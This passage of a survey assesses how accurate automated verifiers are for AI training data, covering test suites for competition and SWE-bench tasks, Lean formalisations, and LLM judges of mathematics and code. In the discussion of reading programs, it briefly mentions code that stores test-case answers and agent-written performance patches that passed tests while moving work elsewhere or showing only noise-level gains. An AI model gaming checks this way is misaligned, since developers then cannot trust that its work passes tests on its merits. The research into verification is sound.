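Tests in early datasets already let many wrong programs pass. In *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) took 50 problems for which a small model had written a passing program, and read one such program for each. With the original tests, about 12 per problem, 62% of these programs were wrong. The researchers added tests by altering existing inputs, keeping a new input only if 30 correct programs all gave the same output. They also dropped problems that still had too few tests. The resulting dataset, CodeContests, had about 204 tests per problem, and the share of wrong programs fell to 4%.

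That 4% is two programs out of 50, so the true figure could easily be 1% or 13%. The 4% also leaves out programs that give correct outputs but take too long. If these count as failures, as they do in programming competitions, 46% of the passing programs were unacceptable.

The added tests also reject some correct programs. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) examined 122 CodeContests problems that came with Python solutions known to be correct, and for 35 of them, some of those solutions failed the tests. Some problems allow several valid outputs, but the tests accept only one. In other cases, the altered inputs broke the rules of the problem, for example by using zero where the problem specifies a positive number. Correct programs can reasonably behave differently on such inputs.

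*CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of error on a larger scale. It compared several test suites on 2,000 competition problems, using programs already known to be correct or wrong. Half the problems have a standard judge, which compares the output with an expected one. The other half need a special judge, a custom program that decides whether an output is acceptable. Before the comparison, the researchers removed invalid inputs, which made up 29% of the tests in CodeContests.

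| Test suite | Wrong programs accepted, standard judge | Wrong programs accepted, special judge | Correct programs accepted, standard judge | Correct programs accepted, special judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 23.7% | 22.3% | 99.0% | 84.7% |
| HardTests | 20.8% | 24.6% | 98.3% | 86.6% |
| TACO | 16.3% | 14.5% | 96.5% | 82.7% |
| CodeContests+ | 14.3% | 16.0% | 96.0% | 96.6% |
| CodeContests+ with targeted tests | 3.7% | 4.0% | 95.9% | 96.4% |

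Shi and colleagues found that the CodeContests tests accept 22% to 24% of wrong programs. Li and colleagues reported a "false positive rate" of 4%, but their figure is the share of passing programs that were wrong. The two studies also used different programs and problems.

The tests in the last row came from a language model that read individual programs and looked for inputs that would make them fail. These tests cut false positives by about three quarters and barely changed how many correct programs were accepted. But Shi and colleagues aimed them at wrong programs that CodeContests+ had accepted, so the improvement may be smaller for new programs with different mistakes.

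Simple problems have the same weakness. Gupta and Joshi describe an extended version of HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks, with 80 times as many tests. It lowered models' measured success rates by up to 19% to 29%. In a study they cite of MBPP, another set of short Python tasks, the original tests accepted 15.3% of the programs that an extended suite rejected, but on inspection only about half of those programs were wrong. Larger suites can contain mistakes, and so can reference solutions. In HumanEval, 11% of the reference solutions were defective.

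### Tests taken from real software projects

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks from Python projects. Each task gives a coding agent a repository and a problem report, and hidden tests check whether the agent's change to the code, called a patch, solves the problem. The tests come from the original fix, and the programmers who wrote them only needed to confirm that this fix worked, whereas tests in competitive programming are meant to cover the whole problem. The same set of tests can therefore accept some incorrect patches and reject some correct ones.

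Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, looked for weak tests by rechecking 11,041 patches that had passed, from the top 30 agents on the leaderboard. They used a language model to write tests for code that the original tests did not reach, and to invent plausible but wrong patches that the new tests should catch. Of the 11,041 patches, 2,184 (19.8%) failed the strengthened tests. One task was to change how the web framework Django passes a database password to another program. The original tests used only text passwords, and 25 patches that passed them failed when the password was a number.

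The estimate depends heavily on how thoroughly researchers check the patches. An earlier method of adding tests had rejected only 105 of the same 11,041 patches. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites two other studies, on different sets of patches. One found that 12.75% of patches were wrong but still passed, and the other found that 7.8% of passing patches were wrong.

The new tests could also be wrong. Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks and found 53 with new tests that required some peculiarity of the original fix. They corrected these tests before reporting the main result. They call this a false negative rate of 10.6%, but *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that the figure is a share of tasks, not the share of correct patches that the tests reject. With those 53 tasks excluded, the strengthened tests still reject 1,683 patches, about 15% of the total.

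In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) looked for the opposite error, in which a test rejects a reasonable fix. In one of their examples, the task is to stop a date-selection tool from crashing when it receives an enormous year. The hidden test requires the tool to return exactly "0-0-0", a requirement that is not in the bug report. A fix that returned the submitted values, as the tool already does for other invalid dates, would stop the crash but fail the test.

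Two LLM judges checked every task's description and tests, and a task counted as too strict only if both flagged it. On tasks that earlier evidence had classified, this procedure flagged 89% of the overly strict ones and 4% of the sound ones. It flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified and 35% of the public part of SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor. The leading agents solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks in Verified, compared with 88% of the others.

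The judges might have flagged hard tasks for other reasons, so Aggarwal and Hu had a language model loosen the flagged requirements and reran 2,186 patches that had failed, of which 61% now passed. But any loosening lets more patches pass. When the researchers forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed, and many of those they inspected were only partial fixes. The 61% is therefore an upper limit on the share of the 2,186 patches that were correct.

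Human reviewers have found similar problems. OpenAI examined 138 tasks in Verified that its o3 model did not solve consistently, and experienced engineers reviewed each one at least six times. Aggarwal and Hu report that at least 59.4% of these tasks had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 tasks, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark.

The two kinds of error partly cancel out in an agent's score. Stronger tests lowered the leading agents' scores by 14.6 points on average, while looser ones would raise them by about 7 to 12 points. An overall score can therefore be roughly right even if many of the verdicts behind it are wrong. The errors don't cancel out in this way when developers use such tests to label training data, because each wrong verdict mislabels an example.

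### Tests written by language models

Many programming problems have no tests, but a language model can write some with little compute. Each test needs an input and an expected output, and if the model gets the output wrong, the test rejects every correct program. If each expected output had a 2% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a suite of 50 tests would be free of errors only 36% of the time. Adding more tests would catch more wrong programs, but it would also make the suite more likely to reject all the correct ones.

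In one audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, language models tried to repair weak test suites for coding tasks, but 61.9% of the time the models' tests were defective and rejected the reference patch.

Developers can avoid this by having the model write only the inputs. Ma and colleagues ran model-written inputs through several reference solutions and kept an input only if a large majority of the solutions agreed on the output. This gave about 60 tests per problem. Shi and colleagues also took their expected outputs from a trusted solution. Both methods produce ground-truth tests only if developers already have a correct solution.

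### What a formal proof guarantees

A formal proof establishes correctness in every case, while tests cover only a finite number. In the proof assistant Lean, a small program called the kernel checks that each step of a proof follows from the rules of logic. The check works the same way even if the proof is long, strange or incomprehensible to people.

The weak point of formal proofs is the formal statement, which someone usually has to translate from a problem in ordinary language. Some faulty statements are too easy to prove. "Every real number whose square is −1 is greater than 10" is true because no such number exists. Any conclusion follows in the same way if the translator accidentally writes contradictory assumptions. Other faulty statements are impossible to prove. For example, Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so it defines 0 − 1 as 0. The seemingly obvious claim that subtracting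 1 from a natural number and then adding 1 gives back the same number is therefore false for zero. A dataset with this statement would label every attempted proof a failure.

Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five Lean benchmarks that reported 4,833 possible faults of these and other kinds. The auditors proved 398 of them mechanically. Some faults inflated models' scores and others lowered them. The total is not an error rate, since one statement can have several possible faults and most have not been proved mechanically.

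Another system in the same survey gives a better indication of the errors translation introduces. It turns proposed answers into formal statements and then tries to prove them. Its precision was 84.5%, so more than 15% of the answers it accepted were wrong, while the rule-based answer checkers above reached about 99%. The figures come from different data, but they suggest that developers who already have a reliable numerical answer would gain little by translating it into Lean.

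People can disagree about whether a translation is faithful. *Fyan* (2026) describes an automated audit that compares formal statements with their source text. In one case, experts accepted a statement because they assumed the spaces were finite-dimensional, as the source textbook does throughout. The audit rejected the statement for omitting that condition. *Fyan* agrees with the audit, on the grounds that nobody may assume a condition missing from the text. In another case, the audit raised a false alarm because it did not recognise the standard name in Lean's mathematical library for the intersection of two subgroups.

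Checking a translation therefore takes the kind of judgement that formal proof was meant to avoid, though usually less of it. A statement is typically much shorter than its proof, and once people have confirmed that the statement is faithful, the kernel can label any number of attempted proofs. This advantage shrinks if a model writes a new statement for every answer, because each statement then needs its own check.

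## How accurate LLM judges are on mathematics

An LLM judge can recognise an answer in an unfamiliar form and assess an argument that has no final answer to compare. Its accuracy at both tasks depends largely on whether its prompt contains a correct answer or solution.

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 as a judge on ten mathematics questions, each with answers from two small models, LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B. GPT-4 judged each pair of answers in both orders, and it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of the 20 judgements. The number fell to 6 when the prompt told it to reason step by step, and to 3 when the prompt included a reference solution. GPT-4 is long obsolete and 20 judgements are very few, but references also helped in larger tests of later models.

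### Questions the judge cannot answer

The references in that test came from GPT-4 itself. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) checked the 40 GPT-4 references for MT-Bench's mathematics and reasoning questions. Fifteen either had a wrong answer or reached the right answer through invalid reasoning.

They corrected these references and added 160 finance questions, many involving calculation, for which financial professionals wrote worked solutions. Six models answered all 200 questions, and people labelled each of the 1,200 responses three times. After dropping the 14% without a clear verdict, the researchers had five of the models judge the rest. Each judge worked once without a reference, once with its own answer as the reference and once with the human-written solution. The table shows how well three of the judges agreed with the human labels, measured by Cohen's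 kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Judge | Judge's own answer to the question | No reference | Own answer as reference | Human-written reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | right | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | wrong | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | right | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | wrong | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | right | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
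| Qwen2.5 7B | wrong | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

Without a reference, the judges did little better than chance on questions they had answered incorrectly themselves. A human-written reference raised GPT-4o's kappa on those questions from 0.16 to 0.81. Both figures come from the same responses, so an unusual mix of right and wrong answers cannot explain the difference. GPT-4o's own answer did not help because it was wrong on these questions.

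Qwen2.5 7B with human-written references also agreed with people more than the much larger GPT-4o did without them.

The reference has to be correct, but a person does not have to write it. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the five judges together reached a kappa of 0.69 when given human-written references, 0.61 when given GPT-4o's answers, which people had confirmed, and 0.46 without a reference. When given references that the researchers had edited to contain a mistake, they reached only 0.21. Developers can therefore save some labour by having a model write the solutions and people check them, but judges may be less accurate with an unchecked reference than with none.

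This study provides little evidence about mathematics alone, because four fifths of the responses are about finance and GPT-4o missed only about ten of the 40 mathematics and reasoning questions.

### Judging without a reference

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) provide much more evidence in *Variation in Verification*. They had 15 models, ranging from a 2-billion-parameter model to GPT-4o, attempt 2,347 mathematics problems 64 times each. Every model then judged a sample of the solutions without seeing the reference answers. The researchers determined which solutions had the right final answer by comparing them with the references, first using Math-Verify and then using other checkers and two language models for the answers it rejected.

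The judges rejected correct solutions more often as problems got harder, but the share of wrong solutions they rejected showed no consistent trend. Judges often solve the problem themselves and compare answers, so a judge that gets a hard problem wrong will tend to reject a correct solution to it. When GPT-4o rejected correct solutions to hard problems, 39.1% of its explanations contained a mistake in its own attempt at the problem. A developer who filters with such a judge loses correct solutions to hard problems, which are already the scarcest kind.

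How well judges caught errors depended most on the strength of the model that wrote the solution. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The comparison is fairly well controlled, because Zhou and colleagues used only problems that every model had got wrong at least once and drew one wrong solution per model for each problem. The gap therefore comes from the solutions rather than the problems.

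Their explanation is that weak models make mistakes that are visible on the surface, such as contradicting themselves, getting basic arithmetic wrong or stopping without an answer. Strong models more often miss a case early on and reason consistently from there, as in Solution D of the coin example. The researchers used GPT-4.1-mini to look for surface errors in 98,782 wrong solutions and found that these errors were rarer in solutions from stronger models.

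The size of the drop is less certain than its direction. Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B come from the same developer and may share misconceptions, although rejection rates fell for nearly all the judges. The labels could also exaggerate the drop. A strong model makes few real mistakes, so a larger share of its solutions labeled wrong may be correct but conflict with a faulty reference answer. The rechecking would have caught equivalent answers in another format, but not misprints in the answer key.

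Even so, a judge that rejects 17% of wrong solutions has a J of at most 0.17, and filtering with it achieves little. When GPT-4o filtered solutions to 181 fairly easy problems, it narrowed the accuracy gap between Gemma2-9B and the larger Gemma2-27B from 10.3 points to 2.5. Filtering helped the strongest solvers much less, which limits its use to developers, who usually want training solutions from the strongest model they have.

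Across all problems, models that solved more also judged better, and the relationship was close to linear. It did not hold on the hardest and easiest problems. On one group of hard problems, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, yet both had a balanced accuracy of about 0.7. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of correct solutions accepted and the share of wrong ones rejected, so guessing gives 0.5. On the easiest problems, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly everything, but their balanced accuracy differed by about 0.1, so a model that can solve a problem can still miss a subtle mistake in someone else's solution.

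Longer reasoning helped in some cases. Two Qwen3 models that reason at length before giving a verdict caught more errors on easy problems than on hard ones, a pattern the ordinary judges did not show. The Qwen3 models still caught fewer errors when the solver was stronger.

All these judges date from 2024 and 2025, and current models would surely score higher on the same solutions, so the absolute scores are out of date. But the models that write training solutions have improved too, and their remaining mistakes are probably harder to spot. A judge's accuracy probably still depends on the solver's strength, and a developer can check this only by testing the judge on wrong solutions from the model that will be trained.

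### Judging with a reference answer

A judge that has the reference answer doesn't need to solve the problem. Yan and colleagues measured how much easier this makes judging, using 2,000 responses, half of them correct, each labelled by at least two people. Slightly more than half the responses are to mathematics problems, and the rest are to logic and general reasoning problems. They left out proofs, and also built a hard set of 1,000 responses on which five capable judges had split three to two.

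| Judge | With answer | Without answer | Hard set, with answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 94% | 80% | 71% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96% | 79% | 72% |
| Qwen3-4B | 92% | 74% | 72% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 81% | 62% | 52% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83% | 75% | 55% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73% | 64% | 43% |

Qwen3-4B with the answer in its prompt was more accurate than Qwen3-235B without it, although Qwen3-235B is almost 60 times larger. The best judge in the study, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, reached 96% accuracy with the answer. Math-Verify reached only 67%, mostly because it failed on multiple-choice and text answers. It reached 86% on numerical answers.

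In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, GPT-4o's labels also agreed closely with human labels, with a kappa of 0.93. A capable model therefore makes few mistakes when deciding whether an ordinary answer agrees with the reference.

Of the 1,000 responses in the hard set, 709 are wrong, so a program that rejected everything would score 71%. GPT-4o scored 73% and Math-Verify 76%. The best scores were 88%, from gpt-oss-120b and from CompassVerifier-32B, a model trained to compare answers. The set was defined by disagreements among five judges, including Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B. It is unfair to those five because at least two of them misjudged each response. GPT-4o was not one of the five.

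Judges also misjudge some of the answer formats that answer checkers get wrong. On the main set, GPT-4o correctly judged 87% of the responses whose answers contain several values and 78% of those whose answers are equations. Yan and colleagues found that judges often reject a correct list of values because its order differs from the reference, or reject an expression because it isn't simplified.

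A small judge can still be useful if it sees only the answers a checker has rejected. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, roughly 17% of the answers that Math-Verify had not accepted were correct. Qwen2.5-7B recovered about half of these, and 84% of the answers it accepted were correct. A 1.5-billion-parameter verifier trained for the task recovered 86%, and 90% of the answers it accepted were correct. These precisions would be poor for a verifier working alone, but Math-Verify has already accepted most of the correct answers. Adding a small judge not trained for the task to Math-Verify raised recall by about three points and kept precision above 98%.

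LLM judges do not always follow the reference answer in their prompt. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced reference answers with different ones in general question answering, and found that judges often did not apply a reference that conflicted with what they had learned in training. Krumdick and colleagues also found that judges sometimes accepted an answer that contradicted the reference. Usually the judge had reasoned badly, but in some cases it identified the reference as wrong and graded the response correctly.

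A judge that overrules the reference can correct a misprint that an answer checker would have repeated. But if the reference is correct and the judge overrules it because it shares the policy's misconception, the check loses the independence that made the reference valuable. A developer can at least look for both cases by logging every disagreement between the judge and an answer checker.

References also help less when there are many acceptable outputs. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a reference answer raised a judge's balanced accuracy on 500 cases from 0.645 to 0.919. According to the paper, part of this gain is mechanical, because a correct answer repeats the reference. On summaries, where many texts are acceptable, the judge with a reference flagged more correct sentences as errors, though the increase was statistically significant under only one of two scoring methods. A mathematical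 proof falls between these cases, because its conclusion is fixed but there may be many valid ways to reach it.

### Grading full proofs

Proof problems have no final answer to extract, so the judge has to assess the argument. Researchers usually compare the judge's marks with those of mathematicians.

The most encouraging results come from olympiad problems with reference solutions. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) tested judges on 1,000 proofs that experts had marked on the olympiad scale from 0 to 7. Each judge received the problem, a reference solution and the proof. The best cheap open-weight models agreed with the experts on whether a proof passes about as well as Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, at a tenth to a hundredth of the cost. The paper also cites 2026 work in which a strong model, given reference solutions and marking schemes,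 agreed with experts as well as experts agree with one another.

This result repeats the earlier finding that a reference can make up for a weaker judge, this time for full proofs and much newer models. It applies to pass-or-fail decisions, which are what a filter needs, but not necessarily to exact marks. It also depends on having an expert's solution, which developers can get for past olympiads but not for most of the new problems they might want to train on.

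Research mathematics is harder to judge. *LemmaBench* (2026) tests models on proving lemmas, the intermediate results in research papers. In one version with 240 lemmas, an LLM judge accepted between 7% and 12.3% of the proofs, depending on the model that wrote them. Expert mathematicians reviewed 44 of the accepted proofs and confirmed between 67% and 83% of them, depending on the model, so the judge clearly accepted some incorrect proofs. The experts reviewed only 10 to 20 proofs per model, which is too few to compare the models reliably.

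A judge with a low false positive rate can still produce this result. If it accepted 24 of the 240 proofs, 6 of them wrong, and nearly all the rejected proofs were also wrong, its false positive rate was only about 3%. A quarter of the accepted proofs would still be wrong because so few of the attempts were correct. The same effect leaves many wrong solutions in a filtered dataset when the problems are hard.

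*LemmaBench* also reports that judges tend to reject proofs for imprecisions that mathematicians would ignore, and suggests treating the judge's score as a stricter lower bound on a model's ability. The score is a lower bound only if the judge wrongly rejects more proofs than it wrongly accepts. The expert review covered accepted proofs, so it can't show which error is more common.

How much detail a proof needs depends partly on convention. *QEDBENCH* (2026) had seven models, including GPT-5.2 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, grade university-level proofs under two sets of marking rules. One set allows a proof to omit steps that a specialist would find trivial. According to the paper, the usual way of using LLM judges correlates poorly with expert judgement. Some of this disagreement may therefore be about how much detail to require, not about the mathematics, and developers can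 reduce that part by stating which steps a proof may skip. However, clearer marking rules will not necessarily stop judges from missing gaps in an argument.

### Errors that judges share

Developers who distrust one judge can use several, but whether this helps depends on how often the judges make the same mistakes. The most obvious case of shared mistakes is a model judging its own answers. In the study by Krumdick and colleagues, judges on average accepted more wrong answers when they had written those answers themselves. The gap was largest when the judge had no reference answer or used its own answer as the reference, and a human-written reference reduced it.

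A strict judge can still miss the kinds of mistakes it tends to make itself. In a later version of *LemmaBench*, GPT-5 was both the best prover and the judge that accepted the fewest proofs. Its strictness shows that it did not automatically accept its own proofs, but it could still have missed such mistakes in them.

Different models also share errors. Kim and colleagues measured this on multiple-choice answers, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) measured it on verdicts. The second study used 92 errors that a specialised decision model had made in grading answers to medical questions. In those cases, three LLM judges gave the same wrong verdict as the decision model 55.8% of the time, about twice the 27.5% expected if their errors were independent.

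Suppose a filter keeps only solutions that two judges both accept, and each judge accepts 28% of wrong solutions to mathematics problems. If their errors were independent, about 8% of wrong solutions would pass both. If the second judge repeated 56% of the first one's false acceptances, about 16% would pass. The second judge would still remove some wrong solutions, but about twice as many would remain as developers would expect if they assumed independent errors.

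Voting can fail more completely on high-confidence errors. The same paper found 84 such errors by one version of the decision model across several grading tasks. The median verdict of the three LLM judges was the same wrong verdict in 82 of them. Some of the 82 may be mistakes in the human labels, which would also make all the judges appear wrong together. Neither result concerns mathematics, where an error is often easier to demonstrate once someone points it out.

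Zhou and colleagues cite a concurrent study of solution verifiers, which found that judging is particularly effective when the judge and the solver come from different model families. This is a reason to choose a judge whose developer did not make the policy model, though such a judge is still not fully independent.

### Whether trained judges stay accurate

Developers often train a smaller model to judge solutions, because prompting a leading model for millions of verdicts is expensive. The training examples come from the models available at the time, and the judge then has to assess solutions from newer ones.

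Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, tested how well trained judges can pick correct mathematics answers without a reference. They collected answers to DeepScaleR's problems from four older models, which solved 17% to 26% of them, and five newer ones, which solved 42% to 50%. They trained each of three judge models in three ways: imitating a teacher model's correct judgements, preferring the teacher's correct judgements over its incorrect ones, and combining the two. Each judge saw one right and one wrong answer from the same model and had to pick the right one. They counted a choice as correct only if the judge made it with the answers shown in both orders.

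All nine judges trained on the older models' answers did worse on the newer models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Of the nine judges trained on the newer answers, eight did worse on the older ones. The judges had become partly specialised in the kind of answer they were trained on. Zhou and colleagues found that stronger models' mistakes are harder to spot, but that would not explain why judges trained on newer answers did worse on older ones.

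Judges trained on newer models' answers did better on such answers than judges trained on older models' answers in all nine comparisons, by 0.3 to 7.6 points. They were also nearly as good on the older answers, and sometimes better. Continuing to train an old judge on new answers gave much of the same benefit. The policy keeps improving during reinforcement learning, so a judge that was accurate at the start could gradually become less accurate, although this experiment did not include a policy that was being trained.

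To retrain the judges, Singh and colleagues needed the reference answers in DeepScaleR to determine which of the new answers were right. Developers whose problems have no reference answers cannot do this. They can retrain a judge on problems that do have answers, but the improvement may not carry over. In 17 of 18 comparisons in the same study, judges did worse on questions they had not seen in training than on new answers to familiar questions, by up to 10.2 points, even though both sets of questions came from the same dataset.

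## How accurate LLM judges are on code

Developers can check a program by running it, which they can't do with a mathematical argument. They therefore use an LLM judge that only reads code mainly when a problem has no tests or the tests take too long to run. *Scalable Supervision for Software Agents via Patch Reasoning* (2025) reports that its judge takes at most a second per patch, while running the tests took about 50 seconds.

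### Reading a program instead of running it

A judge that reads a program has to work out what every step will do, and a familiar name can mislead it. *Agentic Code Reasoning* (Ugare and Chandra, 2026) gives an example from Django in which two patches are meant to print the last two digits of a year, even for years before 1000. The first calls a function named "format" to pad the year to four digits, then keeps the last two. The second takes the remainder after dividing the year by 100. Both appear to turn 476 into 76, but the first crashes because the file defines its own "format" function, which expects a date, not a number. A judge called the patches equivalent, a mistake that running them once would have revealed.

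No general method can decide whether two programs always behave the same way, but running them shows whether they do on the inputs tried. A judge that only reads the code has to choose which inputs to consider and then simulate the program correctly on each.

Models often misjudge code. *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (2026) analysed 6,994 answers from 14 models about program properties such as memory safety. The models missed a real fault 1,069 times and reported a nonexistent one 148 times. When they missed memory faults, they had usually followed the program's normal path without considering hostile inputs. In 27% of all misses, the model described the fault and then explained it away.

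Other faults depend on facts outside the code. In *Delulu* (2026), four judges each saw a correct piece of code and one with an invented element, such as a package that does not exist. The best judge, GPT-5.2-Codex, got both right in 56% to 90% of cases, depending on the type of error. Invented packages were the hardest to spot, though a program that imports one normally fails as soon as it runs. Nobody had yet run the code to confirm the labels, so the judges may have been somewhat more accurate than these figures suggest.

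Reading a program can also reveal faults that tests miss, such as ignoring a requirement no test covers or storing the answers to the test cases. *AutoRefine* (Shahidi, Poon and colleagues, 2026) describes patches that an agent at Meta wrote to make software faster. Some moved work elsewhere instead of removing it, and some had gains no larger than measurement noise. Such patches can pass every functional test.

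### Choosing the better of two programs

*CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the largest comparison of code judges, uses 5,352 pairs of answers built from 1,055 competition problems. The judge chooses between two programs in 2,103 pairs, between two repairs of a faulty program in 2,409, and between two test cases, each an input with an expected output, in 840.

Jiang and colleagues labelled programs and repairs by running them on each problem's tests. Those that passed every test counted as correct, and the rest counted as wrong. They labelled test cases by comparing the expected output with the known one. Each pair has one correct and one wrong answer, so random choice would score 50%. Each judge saw every pair in both orders.

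| Judge | Reasons at length first | Programs | Repairs | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | yes | 82% | 85% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | yes | 79% | 83% | 77% |
| Qwen3-32B | yes | 75% | 75% | 67% |
| Qwen3-8B | yes | 71% | 72% | 54% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | no | 58% | 66% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | no | 59% | 61% | 51% |
| Self-Taught-70B | no | 57% | 60% | 52% |

"Thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, did much better than the others. Qwen3-8B beat Self-Taught-70B, a model almost nine times its size that Meta trained as a judge. On roughly the hardest third of the program pairs, even Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 62%, and most judges scored below 50%. Jiang and colleagues defined these pairs as the ones strong judges most often got wrong, which partly explains the low scores.

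The judges were also less accurate on programs from a stronger model. Twelve of them averaged 79% on programs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 62% on programs by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern in mathematics, but they held the problems fixed. The code set included a problem only if the model writing the programs sometimes solved it and sometimes failed. A stronger model's set therefore contains harder problems, which may explain part of the gap.

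### Why a choice is easier than a label

A developer who filters training data usually has to label each program separately. This is harder than choosing from a pair known to contain exactly one correct program. In a pair, finding a bug in one program shows that the other is correct, and the judge doesn't have to decide how much doubt is enough to reject a program.

Suppose a judge labels both programs separately and a coin toss decides whenever the labels agree. The chance of picking the correct program is then

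(1 + J)/2,

where J is again the share of correct programs accepted minus the share of wrong ones accepted. A score of 82% would correspond to a J of 0.64. But a judge can score well on pairs with a J of zero. If it finds every program convincing, and the correct one always slightly more so, it will choose perfectly and still accept every wrong program when it sees them one at a time.

Jiang and colleagues had judges score each program in a pair separately, from 1 to 5. About half the pairs ended in a tie. The thinking model QwQ-32B gave the correct program the higher score in 46% of pairs, the wrong one in 7%, and both the same score in the rest. Breaking the ties at random would give it an accuracy of about 69%, compared with 77% when it saw both programs together. So ties explain most of the drop in accuracy from scoring programs separately, but direct comparison also seems to help the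 judge see differences.

### Labelling one program at a time

In *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, Jin and Chen (2025) tested single-program judging on more than 700 tasks from HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs (a small set of classic algorithms). The judges were three 2024 models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each was given a task description and a correct program, and was asked whether the program met the description.

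With a prompt that asked only for yes or no, the judges accepted 52% to 78% of the correct programs on HumanEval, 57% to 67% on MBPP, and 63% to 80% on QuixBugs. The test included only correct programs, so a judge that accepted everything would have scored 100%, and these rates don't measure overall accuracy.

When the prompt also asked for an explanation and a corrected program, acceptance rates on HumanEval fell from 52% to 11% for GPT-4o, from 78% to 67% for Claude, and from 59% to 53% for Gemini. Reasoning usually helps, but this prompt asks for the verdict first, so the explanation can't inform it, and the request for a correction only suggests that the program has a fault. Another prompt told the judge to describe what the task requires and what the code does, and then compare the two. With that prompt, GPT-4o accepted 85% of the programs, while Claude stayed at 78%. The test included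 no wrong programs, so it can't show whether GPT-4o had become more accurate or just more lenient.

In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) added a faulty version of each program, bringing the total to over 1,400, and included newer models. The table gives the error rates on HumanEval.

| Judge | Correct rejected, yes/no only | Faulty accepted, yes/no only | Correct rejected, with explanation and fix | Faulty accepted, with explanation and fix |
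|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 2.4% | 73.2% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 2.4% | 36.0% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% | 5.5% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 35.9% | 6.7% | 48.8% | 4.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 17.1% | 84.1% | 6.1% |

The judges mostly erred by rejecting correct programs. The longer prompt made all five stricter, so they accepted fewer faulty programs but rejected more correct ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, J fell from 0.71 to 0.63, but filtering multiplied the odds that a program was correct by about 100 instead of about 30. A stricter prompt can therefore be better for filtering even if it makes the judge worse overall. The figure of 100 is very uncertain, because the judge accepted only one of the 164 faulty programs.

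The false positive rates on training data are probably higher than these, because the faulty HumanEval programs contain planted bugs and a strong model's own mistakes are likely to be harder to see. The false negative rates may be overstated, since some of HumanEval's reference solutions are defective and a judge would be right to reject them. On MBPP, whose descriptions are often a single sentence, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected 58.5% of the correct programs.

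Jin and Chen also sorted the reasons given for 4,190 false rejections. In 48% the judge claimed a logical error, often without naming an input that would expose it, and in 14% it invented a requirement. Developers can check many such claims by asking the judge for an input on which the program fails and running the program on it.

### Order, labels and tone

Details unrelated to correctness also affect judges' accuracy. In CodeJudgeBench, changing which program came first changed some judges' accuracy by up to 14 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least affected. Presentation had a smaller effect. Averaged over 12 judges, accuracy was 70.3% with the full code, 69.3% with the comments removed, and 71.4% with the model's entire response.

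*Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) used the same pairs to test how easily irrelevant statements sway a judge. Without changing the code, the researchers added a sentence about each answer to the prompt, for example that the first came from an assistant with a confident tone and the second from a hesitant one. With this note, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B mostly chose the answer described as confident. It picked the correct program 93% of the time when that program came first and 8% when it came second, compared with 61% and 44% without the note.

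The notes also affected a much stronger GPT model. Zhao and colleagues tested it only with the correct answer first, so each note presented the correct answer favourably, or at least more prominently. Calling a correct repair a "refined revision" raised accuracy from 83% to 93%. Attributing a correct test case to a well-known model lowered accuracy from 77% to 63%. Neither note contains evidence about the code, so the increase is as much a sign of bias as the drop.

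Asking a judge twice doesn't reliably expose the problem. The GPT model repeated its verdict on 85% of program pairs, 93% of repairs and 70% of test cases. Adding a note that the first test case came with rich formatting and trivia raised the share of repeated verdicts on test cases to 82%, while accuracy fell to 61%. Qwen3-4B gave a usable verdict on only 44% of the program pairs, and its accuracy scores leave out the rest.

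### Judges trained on the results of running code

Developers can train a judge to predict test results. In *Aletheia*, Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026) ran programs written for competition problems and grouped them into lists of two to five, each with exactly one fully correct program. They trained judges with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters on 50,000 lists in which every wrong program failed at least half its tests. The programs came from small models.

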